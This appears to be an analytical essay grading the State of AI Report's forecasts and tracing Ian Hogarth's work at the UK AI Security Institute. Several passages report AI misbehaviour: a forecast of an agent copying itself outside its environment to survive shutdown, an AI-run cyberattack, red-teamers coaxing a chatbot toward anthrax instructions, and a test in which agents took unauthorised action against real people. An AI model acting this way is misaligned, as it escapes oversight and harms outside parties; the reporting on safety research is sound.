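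The other safety forecast of 2022 was that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year. It was graded correct solely because of investment in Anthropic, in which Hogarth held shares. The scorecard cites an investment of up to $4 billion in September 2023, while the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* cites a $450 million round from May 2023. Both investments were within the year and far above the threshold, so the discrepancy does not affect the grade.

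The grade depends mainly on whether Anthropic counts, which was also unclear in the 2022 funding chart. In the same deck, Hogarth and Benaich called Conjecture "the first well funded startup purely focusing on AGI alignment", which implies that they did not think Anthropic had that focus. A partial fits this case better than a hit, because the report's definition of a partial includes "the right trend through the wrong actor".

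Benaich's 2023 forecast that global governance would make limited progress beyond high-level voluntary commitments can fairly be counted as correct. The summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul produced declarations and voluntary promises from companies, but no binding enforcement system. It was also one of the safest forecasts on the list, since it would have been wrong only if many governments had agreed on binding rules within a year.

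In 2025, Benaich predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. Soon afterward, in November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an attack of this kind. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 targets, with the model carrying out 80 to 90% of the operation. Only some of the intrusions succeeded. The disclosure led to letters from members of Congress and agency briefings, but no emergency debate.

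The State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* set a clear standard for this forecast before Benaich graded it. A scheduled debate "does not clear the bar", and a hit required an urgent meeting called in response to a specific attack. In October 2026, Benaich gave the forecast a partial because AI risks had reached the UN Security Council on 23 September. The essay defined only a hit, so this grade does not contradict it, but it is generous. The Council had already held a high-level debate on AI in September 2025, before Benaich published the forecast, so he gave half credit for something that was not new, and a miss would have been more accurate.

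By the official grades, three of these six forecasts were right, one was partly right and two were wrong. That is a success rate of 50%, or 58% if the partly right forecast counts as half. This is close to the overall record, but six forecasts are far too few to show whether the authors understand safety better or worse than other subjects.

Three of the nine open forecasts for 2027 carry the Safety label:

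- Hackers relying mainly on AI break into a leading lab and take all the weights of a frontier model that it has not released for download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who had them could run the model without the lab's safeguards.
- A deployed agent copies itself outside its environment and keeps operating after its original instance is shut down.
- American labs officially launch frontier cyberdefence products to help others counter threats from frontier AI.

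The first two will be hard to grade unless someone detects the event and makes it public. A lab might not know that its weights had been stolen, or might keep the theft secret, and investigators could disagree about how much of an attack AI led. The third is much easier to check and much more likely, because labs can make it come true by launching products. Another open forecast, labelled Research, is just "AGI 2027". It sets no threshold for what counts as AGI, so it does not meet the authors' own standard for a forecast.

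### Hits that should have been partials

The clearest grading error concerns image recognition. In 2021, Hogarth and Benaich predicted that a small hybrid model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The record holder, CoAtNet-7, had 2.44 billion parameters and 90.88% accuracy, so a model with about 244 million parameters had to match that accuracy for the prediction to come true. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with 475 million. It had about a fifth of CoAtNet-7's parameters, not a tenth, and made roughly 15% more errors. Hogarth and Benaich wrote in the 2022 deck that it "almost matched" the record, but they graded the forecast "Yes".

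In 2020, Benaich and Hogarth predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters as part of the race to build larger language models. They counted this as a hit in the 2021 deck because Microsoft had demonstrated it could train models with up to 32 trillion, though they added that it was unclear whether such models learned better than existing large ones. Microsoft had demonstrated the engineering, but the forecast was about the language models people would build with it. If Benaich and Hogarth had graded the prediction as a partial hit, the 2020 forecasts would have had four hits, the number forecast on Metaculus.

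The third case is a 2021 prediction about world models, which predict how an environment will change so that an agent can plan or practise without acting in the real one. Hogarth and Benaich predicted that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, would replace other architectures in world models, and that agents trained by trial and error would use these models to surpass humans in large and rich games. As evidence, they cited progress "in this direction" from DeepMind's Gato, which they admitted was not trained by trial and error, and a University of Geneva model that solved tasks in old Atari games. Neither example shows an agent beating people in a large, rich game.

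If these three hits are counted as partials, the record is 30 hits, 16 partials and 23 misses. The strict rate falls from 48% to 43% and the half-credit rate from 57% to 55%.

Other grades are also doubtful. In 2022, Hogarth and Benaich predicted that a leading language model would be trained on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla. Benaich counted the prediction as correct because GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. He conceded that he did not know for sure, and even the reported figure is only 9.3 times as much.

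In 2023, Benaich predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. He graded this prediction a hit, citing "Heart on My Sleeve", which appeared six months before the forecast, and a song that reached number 27 in Germany. He also predicted that a generative AI media company would face an investigation over misuse in the American election, and graded that a partial with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time". But he graded another 2023 prediction a miss with the explanation "not quite yet".

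A strict grader could reasonably make seven more changes beyond the first three. The forecasts on secrecy, alignment funding and training data would become partials. Those on the song, the election investigation and the UN debate would become misses, as would a 2023 chip-company forecast whose wording later changed. With all ten changes, the strict rate is 36% and the half-credit rate is 49%. This reading is harsh, and it doesn't raise the grades of forecasts that Benaich may have marked too low, such as the one about the AI film. The official rates are probably too high, but most of the verdicts stand.

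### Changes to wording and verdicts

The authors broke their promise about wording when they graded the chip forecast. In 2023, Benaich predicted that a large AI company "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company", meaning one that makes chips for running finished models rather than training them. The 2024 deck changed the wording to "acquires or builds", and Benaich graded the forecast a hit because large cloud companies were designing their own chips and OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums. None of this is an acquisition, so the original forecast was a miss. The authors disclose the change in a note on the scorecard, but they present the broader wording as the forecast and still count it as a hit.

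Hogarth and Benaich also changed the wording of their 2020 forecast of a 10-trillion-parameter model. When they graded it in 2021, they added the word "dense", meaning that the model uses all its parameters for every input. This made the forecast stricter, so the edit did not help their score. The scorecard has the original wording.

The authors have done better with their promise not to revise verdicts quietly. In the 2022 deck, Hogarth and Benaich revisited six old forecasts under the heading "better late than never!". They changed four misses to "Yes" and one to "Sort of", and confirmed that they had correctly predicted NVIDIA would fail to buy the chip designer Arm. The scorecard keeps the original verdicts. If it included the changes, their strict rate would now be 54% and their half-credit rate 64%.

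They were right not to count them, because the forecasts had a one-year limit and some of the new evidence was weak. Hogarth and Benaich now said the 2019 forecast about a company changing its governance had come true, because Anthropic had set itself up as a public benefit corporation, which must legally consider a public purpose as well as profit. But Anthropic was a new company, so it had chosen its first structure rather than changed one. They also said a forecast about defence start-ups had come true, because Helsing had raised $100 million. Hogarth was an investor in both Anthropic and Helsing.

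No one appears to have independently graded the whole list. When TIME covered the 2023 edition, it reported that five of the previous nine predictions had proved accurate, but that was the authors' own count. DeepLearning.AI also relied on the authors' grades for the 2024 forecasts, and the Metaculus forecasters were predicting the verdicts rather than checking them. Anyone who wants to regrade the forecasts can download them with the scorecard's short reasons, but the original decks are also worth reading because those reasons omit Hogarth and Benaich's doubt about Microsoft's giant models and their admission about how DeepMind trained Gato.

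## Who uses the report, and what did Hogarth do in government?

Journalists, developers and AI companies read and quote the State of AI Report, but there is little sign that it has changed government decisions. Hogarth's influence on policy is easier to trace. In June 2023 he became chair of a British government taskforce on AI, which grew into the AI Security Institute. In November 2026, the prime minister cited the institute's advice when he called for an international agreement on AI.

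### Readers and citations

On his reference page, Benaich calls the report "the most widely read and trusted independent annual report" on progress in AI. He lists the *Economist*, the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg, *MIT Technology Review* and Harvard's Belfer Center among those that have cited it. He gives no readership figures for the report or its rivals, so readers can't check the ranking. He also doesn't identify the articles that cite the report or say whether they relied on its analysis or just borrowed a chart.

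Slator, TIME and a Korean developers' forum mostly passed on what the report contained, while DeepLearning.AI's reviewers also criticised it. These examples show that people read and share the report, but not that anyone acted on it.

Even a citation in an official paper could be weak evidence of influence, because many of the report's figures come from other people. An official who cites it for Pew's survey on job losses is using Pew's work. The report's own measurements are a better reason to cite it. For example, Benaich maintains a Compute Index, which tracks the size and make-up of the computing clusters used for AI. In the launch letter for the 2023 report (Air Street Press, 2023), he reported that AI researchers used NVIDIA's chips 19 times as much as all the alternatives combined. The most popular chip in papers from 2022 was one NVIDIA had released in 2017. That would help a government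 estimate how long a public computing centre will last.

Benaich wrote the reference page for language models as well as people. He lets developers train models on the site's content and asks for credit where feasible. In answer to one of the page's questions, "What is the best state of AI report?", he recommends his own. A chatbot that calls the report the leading survey may be repeating its publisher's own recommendation.

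### How it compares with other annual reports

The main objection to the report's method is that investors choose its contents and give no rule for choosing. Benaich answers on the reference page that the report is unsponsored, has appeared every year since 2018 and covers research, markets, geopolitics and safety together. He also points to the public scorecard and the institutions that cite the report.

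The scorecard is his best answer, because readers can use it to find his mistakes. But it covers only the forecasts and doesn't show how he picked the other slides. Citations are evidence of reputation more than accuracy. His claim to have "the longest continuous independent record of AI progress" is doubtful, since Stanford University's AI Index first appeared in 2017.

The AI Index has a steering committee of academics and people from industry. Its researchers repeat many measurements each year, such as investment, publications and test scores, which makes it a better source for trends than the State of AI Report. Benaich chooses that report's contents afresh each autumn and sometimes moves topics between sections.

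The International AI Safety Report is closer to a scientific review. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, leads a large group of experts who assess published research on the risks of general-purpose AI, with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international bodies. Hogarth's institute, the AI Security Institute, helped start the project. Its *Third progress report* lists publishing the project's principles among the institute's early achievements.

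Bengio's report is the better place to start for judging how strong the evidence for a particular risk is. Benaich's is more useful for seeing how research, money and politics affected one another in a given year, and he is freer to say who he thinks is winning an argument.

### Hogarth's essay and appointment

In April 2023, Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times*, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that learns on its own and can transform the world around it. He argued that companies were racing to build such a system without knowing how to make it safe. He suggested "the Island", a highly secure facility that would be the only legal place to develop God-like AI. Companies could sell the results only after proving them safe.

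Later that month, the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Hogarth became its chair in June. He was a direct ministerial appointee. Ministers usually make such appointments to short-term, advisory roles, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024). The job therefore gave him much less power than the Island would have required. He could recruit experts and advise ministers, but not stop a company from training a model.

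Hogarth's investments were an obvious problem, since the taskforce would be dealing with companies he partly owned. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what he agreed with the department's most senior official. Four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope:

- Anthropic
- Conjecture, the start-up profiled on the last slide of the 2022 Safety section
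- Lakera, which makes security software for AI systems
- Stability AI, which makes image generators

He sold his shares in the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although it was not in scope.

Hogarth sold the shares at what they were worth in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of their value at the time of sale. This rule was sensible because Anthropic secured a very large investment that September, and Hogarth could otherwise have profited from a rise in its value while advising the government on its industry.

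Hogarth kept his job as a general partner at Plural. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope, and out of government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest. He also promised not to share non-public information from his government work with outside interests. This last promise is the hardest to check. The chair of a body that tests unreleased models could learn which products AI is about to make obsolete, and that information would be valuable to someone investing in companies far outside the institute's scope.

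The department did not publish the register until October 2024, 16 months after Hogarth took the job. The register leaves out investments that officials judged unrelated to his work. It does not mention Helsing, the military AI company in which the 2022 deck listed him as an investor, so readers cannot tell whether he still held those shares or how officials viewed them.

### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

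Hogarth's early recruits included Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine learning professor who became research director. Bengio joined the advisory board. In November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. By the third progress report, the institute had added 23 researchers since October and begun testing advanced models before their release.

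In February 2025, the government changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. According to SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. Hogarth, still the chair, said security had been the focus from the start.

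Critics, including the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw a change of direction. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the group cited a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI. It also warned that the models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own, which could threaten national security. The partnership does support the claim about military uses, but the UK institute did not drop its original concern, and its most prominent warning of 2026 was about humans losing control of AI.

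The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its technical staff is more than a third the size of the group Hogarth and Benaich counted as working full-time on AI safety in 2022, which was 300 people. The institute also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

The institute's weakness is that it depends on the labs' cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to rely less on early access and do more to support other evaluators. It already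 gives away Inspect, a testing tool that several other national safety institutes use, including the American one.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the science and technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, closer to the centre of government. Many of the institute's leaders also changed. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser and start-up founder, had replaced Adam Beaumont as director. Beaumont was returning to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

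Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, has also left. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he expects superintelligence within roughly two to three years and thinks fewer than ten people, mostly heads of labs and national leaders, could slow the race if they agreed to. He makes much the same case for slowing down as Hogarth did in 2023, but with a shorter timetable.

It is unclear whether Hogarth is still the chair. His last published term was due to end on 9 December 2025, according to a register from February 2025, which could not show a later reappointment. The institute's website has named him as chair on a page that also lists Beaumont as interim director, so it describes the leadership before August 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published that September, announced that the chief technology officer would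 become vice-chair but did not name a chair. The government's current "AI Taskforce" is a different body from the one Hogarth led. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that the civil servant Ollie Ilott heads it.

### The institute's work in 2026

Much of the institute's work is trying to make models misbehave. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a *New York Times* reporter describes watching four experts try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm.

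One such test went badly wrong in July. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, researchers had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. They ran it 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs (about 8%) an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour and published an account a week later.

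The conditions were much like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Kahn (2026) argued in *A troubling rogue AI incident ...* that the institute needs much closer oversight. He has a good case, because labs use its findings to show that their models have had outside testing, and about ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The institute deserves credit for its quick disclosure, but researchers who test dangerous behaviour on the live internet also create risk themselves.

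The institute's influence was clearest in November. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham on AI's growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted the main points. AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors thought that self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. They knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

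Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and cited it before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would commit governments to four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
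- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The institute will also publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so the letter was not his only source of advice. Still, he quoted its conclusion in public and gave the people who wrote it a part in the response, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a newspaper citing a slide. His plan is milder than Hogarth's Island, since the four aims would not stop private companies from developing the most powerful systems.

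### Did the report lead to Hogarth's appointment?

There is no good evidence that the report led to the taskforce or to Hogarth's job. In the 2023 launch letter, Benaich explained that the team was "one member short" because Hogarth had stepped back to focus on the taskforce. He also recalled that past editions had warned about big labs neglecting safety, but he did not claim that the warnings had this effect. He makes no such claim on the reference page either, although he lists the report's other marks of authority there at length and had every reason to mention a connection if he knew of one.

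The government announced the taskforce's funding before Hogarth became chair, which also suggests that the idea did not come from his appointment. Kahn credits de Zoete, then an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, with helping to conceive the institute. The report may still have helped Hogarth get the job. Five editions had given him a public record on AI, but so had his essay and his investments, and it is impossible to say how much each one helped.

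Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped with the 2022 Safety section, also went into government, as an adviser on AI to the technology secretary. So two of the people behind a slide praising Britain's early attention to AI risk were soon working on Britain's response to it, though nothing suggests that they wrote the slide to get jobs. When Benaich described the taskforce in 2023 as Britain moving first, he was writing about a body run by Hogarth, his co-author a year earlier.
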